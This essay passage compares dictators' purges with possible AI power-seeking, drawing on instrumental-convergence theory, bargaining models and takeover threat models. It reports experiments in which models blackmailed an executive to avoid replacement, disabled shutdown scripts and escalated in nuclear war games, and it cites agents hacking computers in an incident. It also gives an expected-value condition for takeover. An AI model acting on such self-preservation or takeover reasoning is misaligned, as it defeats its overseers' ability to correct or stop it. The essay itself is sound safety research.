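The statistical studies of purges compare the two cells in the top row. They might show, for example, that rulers purge in 5% of years when there is little to gain and 20% when there is much to gain. If drives and incentives simply add up, human drives account for 5 points in both columns, and an agent without them would purge in 0% of the low-gain years and 15% of the high-gain years. But if incentives only affect a creature that already has the drives, an agent without them would never purge. Both possibilities fit the top row equally well, so data on more dictators wouldn't show which is right.

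Sudduth's finding that rulers purge when they have the opportunity is open to this objection, because rulers with a constant drive who waited for a chance to act on it would produce the same pattern.

Comparing calm rulers with violent ones helps only a little, since even a calm dictator had usually fought hard to become one.

But if the historical record contains no evidence about agents without human drives, as this version of the objection claims, it can't show that they would be harmless either. Pinker's explanation of despots has the same gap, because it too is based only on despots with testosterone. The objection is a reason to set the history aside, and we would then have to look for evidence in theory and experiments with machines.

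It also assumes that machines belong in the bottom row, and for the AI systems that people now use, this isn't obvious.

### Drives learned from human writing

Language models have no primate ancestors, but they do learn from people. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, most of which people wrote. Then, as LeCun and Manyika discuss, people rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those rated highly.

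Suppose the text is a novel in which a king hears his soldiers cheering for his brother. To predict the next chapter well, a model has to pick up that the king probably feels threatened, that threatened kings have people watched, and that a brother who notices the watchers may flee. The model can learn all this without hormones or a childhood. What it has learned may then affect how it behaves when someone puts it to work and it reads in an email that a colleague plans to replace it.

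Interpretability researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for this kind of learning in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the patterns of internal activity that went with each emotion. The patterns also appeared outside fiction. When a user described taking increasing doses of a painkiller, for example, the pattern for fear grew stronger and the one for calm grew weaker.

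The researchers then tested whether the patterns changed what the model did. In one invented scenario, the model was an email assistant at a company and learned from the emails that the executive about to replace it was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to blackmail him in 22% of runs. It did so more often when the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation and less often when they strengthened the pattern for calm.

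The result for anger bears on the difference between vengeance and calculation. A moderate increase in the anger pattern made blackmail more common, but a large increase led the model to tell the whole company about the affair instead. Blackmail can serve a purpose, because the executive might give in to keep his secret. Once everyone knows the secret, the model has nothing left to threaten him with. A furious courtier might still expose it, but an unemotional agent trying to keep its job would have no reason to.

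Anthropic doesn't claim that the model feels anything. The researchers also forced the patterns to unusual levels, so the experiments show what the patterns can do, but not how often they do it in normal use. The version of the model that Anthropic released rarely uses blackmail. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that human emotions are irrelevant to how a machine behaves.

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts the argument that training must make a capable system single-mindedly seek power. He thinks models are psychologically messier, because they absorb many humanlike motivations, or personas, from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these. This doesn't entirely reassure him, since a model might develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person, or imitate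 the many science fiction stories in which an AI rebels. Amodei therefore treats human psychology as one way the danger could arise, whereas Pinker treats it as a reason to dismiss the danger. Amodei offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, and he runs a company that sells these models, but he also has access to more of the internal research than outsiders do.

If he is right about personas, LeCun's remark in Seoul about fine-tuning matters more than it seems to, because developers use fine-tuning to choose which of the available characters the model will usually be. Fine-tuning may work very well most of the time, but a developer who tests only ordinary conversations could miss a suspicious streak that appears only when the model has something to lose, just as a ruler may be unable to judge a general's loyalty until the general has a chance to rebel.

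### Models in a crisis

Crisis simulations put models closer to a ruler's position. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against one another. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model gave in or withdrew, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

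Calculation could explain much of this behavior, even though it resembles that of proud and suspicious leaders, and the models' training data certainly includes a great deal about such people. A player who can't trust the other side's announcements faces the same problem as a ruler who can't trust his general's oath. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline, so its situation clearly mattered, and a fixed temperament alone can't explain the change.

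Payne's instructions also gave the models a side to lead and a contest to win. A model that refuses to surrender may just be playing the game. Human players in war games know that no one will die, and a model may have learned from descriptions of such games that players take risks real leaders avoid. Without human players in the same games, we can't tell whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

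Neither the Anthropic experiments nor the war games tested whether a model minds being outranked when rank has no practical use, so they provide little evidence about status. Researchers could easily adapt Maner and Mead's experiments on jealous leaders by putting a model in charge of several others. If a model whose position was insecure gave its best subordinate a minor job such as timekeeping, the next step would be to test whether it still did so when losing the leadership would have no effect on its task.

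### Whether the model is only playing a part

The usual objection to this evidence is that the models are playing roles. The blackmail scenario reads like a thriller, in which an assistant about to be replaced happens to find a compromising secret, and the emails contain little else. A model trained on many thrillers may produce blackmail because it fits the plot, just as it would write a love scene if the emails had set one up. On this view, the experiment measures the model's knowledge of fiction.

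The objection is a good reason to distrust the percentages. A scenario designed to tempt a model will produce more bad behavior than ordinary office work, so 22% in an invented company doesn't mean 22% in a real one. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes it is being tested.

It is less convincing as a reason not to worry. A model playing a role can still do real harm, just as an actor playing a furious man can break a real window. If a model controls a real email account and the emails resemble the thriller closely enough, it may send a real threat. The risk then depends on how easily events outside the laboratory trigger the role and how long it lasts once they do.

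Models may differ most from rulers in how long they keep up a role. Kim Jong Un could have resented his uncle's feeble clapping for three years, and Hongwu kept finding accomplices of his dead chancellor for more than a decade. A model with no memory between conversations can't carry a grudge from one to the next. It may be suspicious in one conversation and trusting in the next because someone phrased the instructions differently. Imitated paranoia would then be more erratic than real paranoia, and harder to organise a purge around. But many AI agents now work for long periods and keep notes. If an agent writes down that a supervisor is hostile, it will read the note later and may interpret whatever the supervisor does next in that light. Its suspicion would then survive contrary evidence much as a ruler's does, even if no instance of the model stays suspicious for long on its own.

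The role-playing objection also can't support the projection objection, because the two conflict. Pinker, LeCun and Zador argue that machines lack our drives because they lack our evolutionary history. If a model plays a jealous king convincingly whenever the situation seems to call for one, its behavior does depend on that history, through the books it learned from. Psychological causes of human behavior can therefore carry over to a machine that learned to imitate people.

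This also affects the replacement test, because a language model isn't quite the unemotional agent the test calls for. If it purged, we couldn't be sure whether it had worked out that a purge was useful or had copied rulers who purge. To tell the difference, we would have to change the incentive and keep the story the same, for instance by making the rival completely harmless but just as insolent.

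### Models also learn restraint

Human writing includes the retired generals of the Song dynasty as well as the purges of the Ming, and it contains far more about keeping promises than about poisoning ministers. Rossi thought a robot should know that coffee isn't worth a life, and in 2019 giving it that knowledge seemed to require difficult engineering. A language model learns at least that much from ordinary text, in which killing for coffee is very rare and appalls people. As with Pinker's dam, a model that knows this may not act on it. But the Anthropic experiments suggest that what a model has learned about calm can affect its actions, just as what it has learned about desperation can.

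This could make a language model safer than the emotionless agent of the replacement test, which would have an ambitious general shot if the other officers didn't care about him. A model that had absorbed ordinary human scruples might post him to an embassy instead. Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts and LeCun's proposal to give it empathy are attempts to build in such scruples deliberately.

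According to an article quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), Bengio argued at a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives and desires. Leaving out goals would remove the reason to press Russell's button. But a system trained to predict human writing also learns to predict people who have goals, and it may start acting like one of them when asked to get something done.

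Restraint that a model learns by imitation is probably no more reliable than suspicion learned the same way. People's scruples sometimes fail too. Many of the men who carried out Stalin's quotas had presumably been taught as children not to kill, and they killed anyway when refusing would have made them suspects.

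## Which of the ruler's incentives an AI system would share

An AI system might have a ruler's reasons for acting against people even if it had learned nothing from rulers. In the historical cases, those reasons came mostly from six features of the ruler's situation. An AI system would share some of these features much more clearly than others.

| Feature of the ruler's situation | Would an AI system share it? |
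|---|---|
| His goals require him to stay in office | Yes, if its task is long. A robot that has five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from surviving the afternoon. |
| Other people can remove him | Yes. Its developers can switch it off, retrain it or replace it. |
| Nobody can enforce promises between him and his rivals | Partly. Courts have power over the companies that run AI systems, but an AI system can't sue anyone who breaks a promise to it. |
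| He and his rivals can't see each other's intentions | Mostly. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity, which nobody can do to a general, but they understand little of what they find. |
| He is sometimes unusually strong | Unclear. This depends on how fast AI systems improve and how many of them are about equally capable. |
| He depends on some of the people he might remove | Yes, at first. It needs people to generate electricity, make chips and repair machines. |

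Retraining has no close counterpart in a ruler's life. A president who loses office still wants his land reform and may return to finish it. A developer who retrains an AI system can leave it running with a different goal, as if plotters had captured the president and made him support the landlords. That could be worse for the original goal than shutdown, because a capable agent would now be working against it.

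Dependence on people, however, restrains an AI system more than it restrains a ruler. A ruler who shoots his generals can replace them with his colonels, but an AI system that killed the technicians at its power stations could not replace them until it had machines that could do their work. This gives the system a good reason to leave people alone for the time being, but also a reason to become less dependent on them.

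### Means that serve almost any goal

The best-known statements of instrumental convergence come from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom calls a means convergent if it would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, acquiring resources and information, improving one's own thinking, and keeping options open. Nearly all of these are ways to get or keep power, meaning the ability to affect what happens.

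Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, his claim that a high level of intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. Pinker and LeCun similarly separate intelligence from the urge to dominate. Bostrom's version is less comforting, because a very intelligent machine might lack both a wish to rule people and any concern for them.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) turned these ideas into an argument with six premises. The first three are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that agents with the goals their makers intended will be much harder to build than agents with other goals that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some of those misaligned agents will seek power over people, that the problem will grow until humanity as a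 whole has lost power, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. The comparison with purges bears mainly on the fourth premise, that misaligned agents will seek power.

### When a takeover would be rational

Carlsmith has since written that his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. An agent may have some incentive to seek power and a stronger incentive not to. His later *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out what else must be true before an AI system would rationally try to take over.

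Some of the conditions concern the AI system's abilities. It has to be able to make plans, its behavior in this case has to come from planning, and it has to stick to the plan long enough to carry it out. Taking over also has to be among the plans it considers. Most people who go out for coffee never think of conquering the world to make sure they get it, and they would reject the idea if they did. Other conditions concern the system's motives. It has to care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and then be useful.

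Whether the attempt is worthwhile then depends on five things: how good the best peaceful option is, how much the system would value having taken over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad a failed attempt would be. Carlsmith assumes that the system weighs these roughly as a calculation of expected value would. Let *B* be the value of the best peaceful option, *S* the value of success, *I* the system's dislike of the means, *F* the value of a failed attempt and *p* the chance of success. The system attempts a takeover if

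*p*(*S* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*.

With *S* fixed at 100, the chance of success that it needs varies a great deal.

| Best peaceful option (*B*) | Dislike of the means (*I*) | Failed attempt (*F*) | Chance of success must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 90 | 0 | −100 | 95% |
| 90 | 20 | 0 | no chance is high enough |

A dictator who expects his successor to kill him would fare very badly if he gave up power peacefully, which is one reason he may risk a purge that could provoke a coup. An AI system that gets most of what it wants by doing its job is more like a ruler who can retire comfortably. It would still gain something from power, but it would need very good odds to risk what it already has.

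Carlsmith thinks that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others who made the classic argument for AI risk relied heavily on the assumption that the system could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is almost certain, the system can ignore how bad failure would be. If it has many routes to choose from, it can probably find one that its values don't rule out, as Russell's coffee robot locks the door when its designers have penalised only violence. It then needs to value control only slightly more than the best peaceful option. Bostrom imagined a machine whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. An agent would take over for so small a gain only if doing so involved almost no effort or risk.

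Even such an agent's interest in taking over would depend on the kind of takeover available. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who would gladly accept a flourishing kingdom if it were handed to him, but who can get it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. He might not want a wasteland even if he had no objection to killing.

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith concludes that AI agents already meet many of the conditions on ability and motive, and that future agents will by default meet these or similar conditions. He is much less sure that the incentives will favour a takeover, even for superintelligent agents. Many tasks people want done are too short for large-scale power to be useful, although helping a company grow for five years might be long enough.

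He considers it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system would have a decisive lead if AI improves extremely fast. But somewhat weaker AI systems would exist by then, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the stronger one. These weaker systems might side with the stronger one, though, as a presidential guard might join a plot against the president.

### What theory predicts about an agent whose goals we don't know

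Tarsney tries to state precisely what is true in instrumental convergence. He imagines an agent that always maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and whose preferences come from a random draw that favours no outcome. He counts the agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, including gambles between them.

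For example, such an agent might choose between a restaurant that serves soup and fish and one that serves soup, fish and steak. If it never likes two dishes equally, there is a one-in-three chance that steak is its favourite, in which case it chooses the longer menu. Otherwise the restaurants are equally good and it picks one at random. We can therefore predict that it will choose the longer menu two times in three without knowing which dishes it prefers.

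Survival also adds options without removing any, because a living agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do. Free information works the same way, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney proves a stronger result for gains that expand an agent's options in every direction, as more money or computing power might. An agent that cares about anything at all will almost certainly choose such gains, and may accept some risk to get them.

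But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney shows that we often can't rank such choices by power in a way that predicts which one an agent will make. With four possible futures, his proof amounts to a choice between two kinds of influence. The agent can take a veto, which rules out any one future it picks and leaves the other three equally likely, or a boost, which raises the chance of any one future it picks to a half and leaves each of the others with a sixth. An agent that likes three of the futures and dreads the fourth is certain to get one it likes with the veto, but has only a five-in-six chance with the boost. An agent that wants only one of the four has a one-in-three chance of getting it with the veto and a one-in-two chance with the boost. We can't say which kind of influence an agent will seek unless we know which kind of agent it is.

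Rulers differ in this way too. A ruler who wants only to avoid being overthrown would give up a lot for a veto over military appointments, while one who cares only about his land reform might trade it for a bigger budget.

The important exception is an agent that could gain absolute power, or something close to it. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is at least almost as good as any other position, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is more informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining that kind of control, and relatively uninformative about AI systems in a world with many agents, where even the strongest can't hope for it and seeking power is risky. Even an agent that could gain such control might not seek it if it already expects a very good result without extra power.

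Tarsney also distinguishes gaining power from taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings he asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken any from the others. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because then one can be sure of getting what he wants only if the others can't stop him. A ruler and an ambitious general are in that position. An AI system and its developers would be too, if it wanted to finish a task that they wanted to stop.

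Tarsney makes clear that none of this shows that real AI systems have anything like randomly drawn goals. He also takes no position on how hard it is to give a machine the goals we want.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that arguments about AI often run together. The first is that power may help with many goals, and the second is that agents may therefore pursue some of it. The third, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is much stronger. It holds that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad illustrates the difference with a person who finds money useful for nearly all his plans but still doesn't rob a bank, even though he knows he could get away with it. Bostrom's definition moves directly from usefulness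 to pursuit, and Thorstad thinks each step needs its own argument.

The usual informal argument is that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals we don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that a system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned but hardly threatening. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept human disempowerment to get it. He agrees that training can go wrong. One agent learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see the dry tomatoes it was supposed to water, and another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. But these were very simple systems, and language models understand what people mean much better.

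Thorstad illustrates this with an example from Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments on them. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that the model understands the objection, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do. A general planning to rebel would also swear loyalty, and Thorstad himself points out that a system hoping to disempower people would hardly tell us so.

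He also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), the best-known attempt to prove that agents tend to seek power. In a simple case, a patient agent can settle in any of five rooms or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. If we assign six different rewards to these six places at random, shutdown gets the largest only one time in six. So under most assignments, the agent does better to stay switched on.

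Thorstad first objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. An agent might keep its options open without needing anyone else's resources. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

In his second objection, he replaces the shutdown state with a network of harmless states he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only do things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states, the largest reward falls there 20 times in 25, so the same style of reasoning implies that most agents will choose it. If that works, developers have an easy way to get rid of an unwanted agent. If it doesn't, because an intelligent agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states was never much evidence of what the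 agent would do.

The third objection is that shuffled goals reveal little about an agent's actual goals. A person's upbringing makes some goals far more likely than others. So although there are many more ways to harm an old lady at a road crossing than to help her across, it doesn't follow that someone who helps her was lucky not to want to rob, blackmail or murder her. Carlsmith makes a related point, which he credits to Ben Garfinkel. Engineers don't arrange car parts at random, so the fact that most arrangements don't form a working car is no reason to expect a car to break down.

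These are strong objections to counting goals, but they weaken Russell's argument less, because it doesn't depend on the coffee robot's designers choosing its job at random. Thorstad's best reply to Russell is that a well-trained robot would have other values that outweigh fetching the coffee. Neither the theorem nor his objections to it can settle whether the robot would have those values or whether they would hold when the stakes were high, because both depend on how developers train it.

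Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that power is useful for many goals but deny that this alone predicts what a given AI system will do. Thorstad wants a much stronger argument before governments act on fears of a catastrophe. Tarsney observes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

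### Why people and AI systems might fail to make a deal

The discussion so far has left out what others might do. An AI system would have to consider what people will do, just as a ruler has to consider what his generals will do next. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the political science of war to this situation. He considers AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with ours, and are roughly as powerful as human beings.

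War is wasteful, so both sides should normally prefer a deal. If a war over 100 units would destroy 20 of them and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from fighting, and any division that gives both more than 40 is better for both. But if each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56. Satisfying both would then take at least 112 units, so no division of the 100 will work.

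Goldstein expects disagreements like this to be common. A multiple-choice test score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a conflict, and there is no record of earlier wars between people and machines. People may also be overconfident because they assume that AI systems will always be docile. Dictators make similar errors about a crowd's loyalty, but their errors are caused by fear, while these are caused by how different people and AI systems are.

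Better measurement wouldn't solve the commitment problem here any more than it would for the ruler and the rising general, because AI systems are getting stronger and may later break any deal they make now. But at present, people are in the ruler's position and AI systems are in the general's. People can dismiss a system at any time, and they have a reason to do so before it grows too strong. The structural argument for purges is therefore partly an argument that people will act first.

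An AI system that foresaw this would have to choose between waiting and striking early. A rising power usually gains by waiting, but a particular AI system may not be rising. Its developer might replace it within months with a stronger system that has different goals. It would then be like a general nearing retirement, and the long-term growth of AI would not help it. It would have much less reason to resist replacement if its successor had the same goals.

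Goldstein adds that sudden changes in power are more dangerous than gradual ones, because the weakening side has less time to find allies or reach a settlement. He worries about abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow, and about AI systems that help improve AI systems.

Some deals would change who is stronger. If an AI system accepts an off switch in return for a guaranteed share of computing time, it gives up its means of making people honour the guarantee. The generals of the Song dynasty accepted this kind of bargain when they retired. If people let an AI system improve itself a little, they make it stronger in the next negotiation.

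### Commitments that might hold

People could make some promises to an AI system that a dictator can't make to his general, because courts and legislatures have power over the people who make the promises. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with us. A system that could own an account and sue a company for emptying it would have a better peaceful option, and so less reason to gamble on a takeover. But a legislature that grants these rights can repeal them, and a court can enforce a contract against an AI system only while people are strong enough to carry out the court's rulings.

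He also proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities, which would directly address the shift in power. A cap that only one company observed would do little, since its competitors would keep improving their systems. Developers and governments would therefore first have to solve a commitment problem among themselves.

Software may also be able to make promises that people can check. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AI systems that bargain with each other and can place verifiable constraints on their own later behavior or hand their remaining decisions to a successor. They might learn of each other's commitments through a server that both trust. A general can't show the ruler how he will decide next year. Between an AI system and people, though, only the AI system could offer this kind of proof, and people can't yet read a model's internal workings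 well enough to rely on it.

Some of Goldstein's other proposals could make matters worse. He suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a clear border to respect and something to lose. Borders have helped people limit wars, but a territory with its own power stations and factories would also make AI systems less dependent on us, much as a province of his own would make a restless general less dependent on his ruler.

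### Disabling people and killing them

A ruler can often stop a general from rebelling by posting him to an embassy. Similarly, an AI system that wanted to stop people from interfering might not need to kill them. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that it might only have to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already restrict what their citizens can own. People could lose all influence over the direction of civilisation and still have homes, friends and meaningful work.

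How far a system would go depends partly on how large its goals are. A system that advises on a single share purchase in the next minute has no use for control over society. One that wants to make as much money as possible, forever, might have reason to prevent even slight human interference, since it could reduce its earnings. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop goals that large.

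Zador's point about retaliation also applies here, especially since people could use whatever AI systems they still controlled. A hostile system might therefore do better to hire people than to fight them. Bales notes that trade could still disempower people, since a rich employer can gain a great deal of control over them without making threats.

He also describes a middle range of capability in which controlling people makes the most sense. A weaker system couldn't succeed, while a far more capable one could do our work better than we can and would have little to fear from us, so it would have less reason to rule us or get rid of us. Goldstein likewise says that his bargaining model stops applying when one side is vastly stronger, because people don't negotiate with ants. Dictators seldom become that much stronger than their rivals. Even Stalin at the height of his power needed an army,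 whose members could have turned on him.

A large lead therefore weakens the motive behind preventive purges, but it doesn't make us safe. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligent system to have many strange preferences, none of which it could best satisfy by keeping today's people alive, happy and free. It would want the resources we use, and it could destroy us without hating or fearing us, as a road builder destroys an ants' nest.

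They also argue that people would remain dangerous, regardless of their own strength, because they could build another superintelligence. That rival might force the first system to share its resources, or destroy it. Because people would determine how soon a rival could exist, a new system might even have to act before it was ready. Hongwu may have had a similar reason to fear his generals on his grandson's behalf.

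That gives the system a reason to stop people from building AI, which it could do by controlling chip factories and large data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention a second solution, which is for the system to get so far ahead that no later rival could inconvenience it. Either way, it could leave people alive. Killing them would be simpler only if guarding the factories took more effort than killing everyone, or if some people could build a rival in secret.

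Competition for resources is harder to rule out as a reason for killing, but whether a system would act on it depends on how much the system cares about us. If it could gain a million units of resources by using everything within reach, and sparing humanity meant giving up 10 of them, it would spare us as long as it valued our survival at more than 10 units. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2025 in notes on how many people would die in a takeover, although he thought very many still might. A system with no concern for us, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, would not give up the 10 units.

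The calculation also leaves out deaths during the takeover. A system only slightly stronger than its opponents has more reason to use drastic methods, because it can't be sure of controlling the survivors. Goldstein adds that the customs that limit human wars might not help. Armies sometimes spare each other's civilians because each side has civilians to protect, but AI systems may have none, and their data centres may be inside our cities.

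### How models have behaved when people threatened their tasks

Current AI systems are much too weak to take over, but tests can show whether they do harmful things because those things are useful. The clearest cases arise when someone is about to stop the model from finishing a task.

In 2025 Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was going to shut down. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown script and kept working. This looks like Russell's coffee robot. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had to both finish the problems and accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered with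 the shutdown after it had clarified the instructions.

The ambiguity matters because a conscientious employee might also keep a computer running if he thought his boss wanted the work finished. But an AI system in real use will often receive conflicting instructions, and its developers won't always notice in time. A useful test would be to shut a model down after it finishes the last problem. If it resists only while problems remain, the task explains its behavior. Resistance after the work is done must have another cause, perhaps a humanlike attachment to survival that the model picked up from its training text.

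Anthropic's blackmail experiment leaves the same uncertainty. Blackmail was a sensible way for the model to avoid replacement, but the model also blackmailed more often when researchers strengthened its pattern for desperation, so the usefulness of blackmail alone doesn't explain how often it happened.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 affected a real company, so nobody can dismiss it as a model acting out a story. If METR is right about the agents' motive, the attack was a small example of instrumental convergence. It also counts against Thorstad's claim, published the month before, that language models' moral understanding makes them much less likely to exploit badly specified goals. The agents broke into other people's computers even though they presumably knew that people disapprove of it.

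On METR's account, the agents wanted information and didn't need to remove the people who could switch them off to get it, so the incident resembles a burglary more than a purge. The agents could plan and cared about a result, as Carlsmith's conditions require, but their task was short, so they lacked the long-term goal that would make a takeover worthwhile. An agent with the same disregard for other people's property but a five-year task would have more reason to consider who might stop it before it finished.

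## What an analogy with human rulers can and cannot prove

Evidence about human rulers bears on AI systems only through an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes such an argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two things to support the conclusion that they are alike in some further way. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and rotate as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was reasonable to think they might have life too. The similarities were real, but nobody has found life on any of those planets.

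Reid gave no reason to think that the features he listed are enough to produce life. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that, in the known case, the shared features be causally connected to the feature we want to infer. She also required that no known difference between the two cases remove an essential cause. Physicists once explained heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

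Paul Bartha has more recently turned these requirements into a procedure. Anyone who offers an analogy has to state what produced the result in the known case, then ask whether the same connection could hold in the new one. The argument fails if the new case is known to lack something the connection depends on. Bartha calls such a difference a critical disanalogy.

Unlike John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century, neither philosopher simply counts similarities. Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they agree in the next one. But there is no agreed way to count properties, so someone could raise the score for rulers and AI systems by adding that both receive reports, give instructions and have names.

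Some similarities count against the conclusion of an analogy. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, when it would have been more likely to support life despite being less like Antarctica. Similarly, an AI system that needs people to run its power stations resembles a ruler who needs his officers, but this need is a reason not to purge them. A system that needed nobody would be more dangerous, even though it would be less like a ruler.

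In the structural account of purges, a ruler removes people because they could overthrow him, he can't tell who is loyal, and nobody can enforce a promise. AI systems would share several of these conditions. Critics reply that the conditions produce purges only in someone who feels fear, pride or anger. If the critics are right, AI systems' lack of those feelings is a critical difference from human rulers, and the argument from analogy fails. But the analogy can't settle whether they are right, because that is the point in dispute.

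While the point stays open, Bartha's procedure supports only the modest conclusion that the danger deserves investigation. Charles Darwin claimed little more for his comparison of natural selection with the breeding of farm animals. He said it made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", and then tested whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal rules, so a stronger conclusion would have to rest on the facts about rulers and machines.

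### Illustration, mechanism and likelihood

People use the comparison with purges to illustrate an idea, to show that a mechanism exists, or to estimate how likely an AI takeover is. These uses need very different amounts of evidence.

An illustration only has to be clear. The example of a president who sends a popular general to an embassy shows why an agent might remove someone it doesn't hate, and it works just as well if the president is invented. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that stories in general convey concrete risks well but predict badly, because most are far too specific to be probable and they tend to rely on short, simple chains of causes.

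Illustrations can also mislead researchers. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the light for the patterns a vibrating fork would produce. Quantum theory later explained the light differently. Researchers who picture AI systems as usurpers may likewise design tests around secrecy and betrayal, and pay too little attention to a system that gains control because everyone finds it convenient.

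One well-understood case may be enough to show that a mechanism exists. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that scientists can sometimes generalise from a single careful experiment if they control the materials and know the background conditions. Nobody has that control over a dictatorship, but Sudduth's finding that rulers purge when their officers are weak is still good evidence that incentives affect when human rulers purge. To show that the same mechanism exists in a machine, we would need a case in which human drives didn't cause the behaviour.

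An estimate of likelihood needs a reference class, a set of similar cases in which somebody has counted how often the outcome did and didn't happen. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI, while acknowledging that such a system is in a real sense unprecedented.

The answer can depend on which group we compare AI systems to. In Sudduth's data, dictators purged in one year out of ten. Hardly any employees try to overthrow the company they work for, though many have goals their managers don't share. An AI system that answers customers' emails seems more like an employee, and one that runs an army more like a dictator. We can't choose between the two rates without first knowing which similarities matter, and that is what we hoped to learn from the analogy.

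### A catalogue of precedents

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, the LessWrong essay that compares the Jacobins with the Bolsheviks, appeared in January 2026. It lists 13 ways a superintelligent AI system could go wrong and gives historical or biological precedents for each. Its section on power-seeking claims that almost any capable agent will try to gain control over its surroundings, and that this takes competence but no spite or ambition. Besides revolutionary movements, it cites religious orders that sought influence over kings and schools, and the US Department of Homeland Security, which began with counterterrorism and later gained authority over immigration, cybersecurity standards and disaster response.

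The essay works well as illustration, which is close to its stated aim of showing that worries about AI follow patterns that recur in our world. But it also says that revolutionary movements "almost always" discover that their most urgent task is to grab power, and five examples can't support a claim about how often that happens.

Suppose there have been 100 revolutionary movements. Whether 10 or 95 of them seized the army, the press and the courts, a writer looking for examples could find five good ones. The length of the essay's list is therefore weak evidence of how common such seizures were, especially because the author wrote the essay with extensive help from an AI system, and such systems can produce fitting examples for almost any claim.

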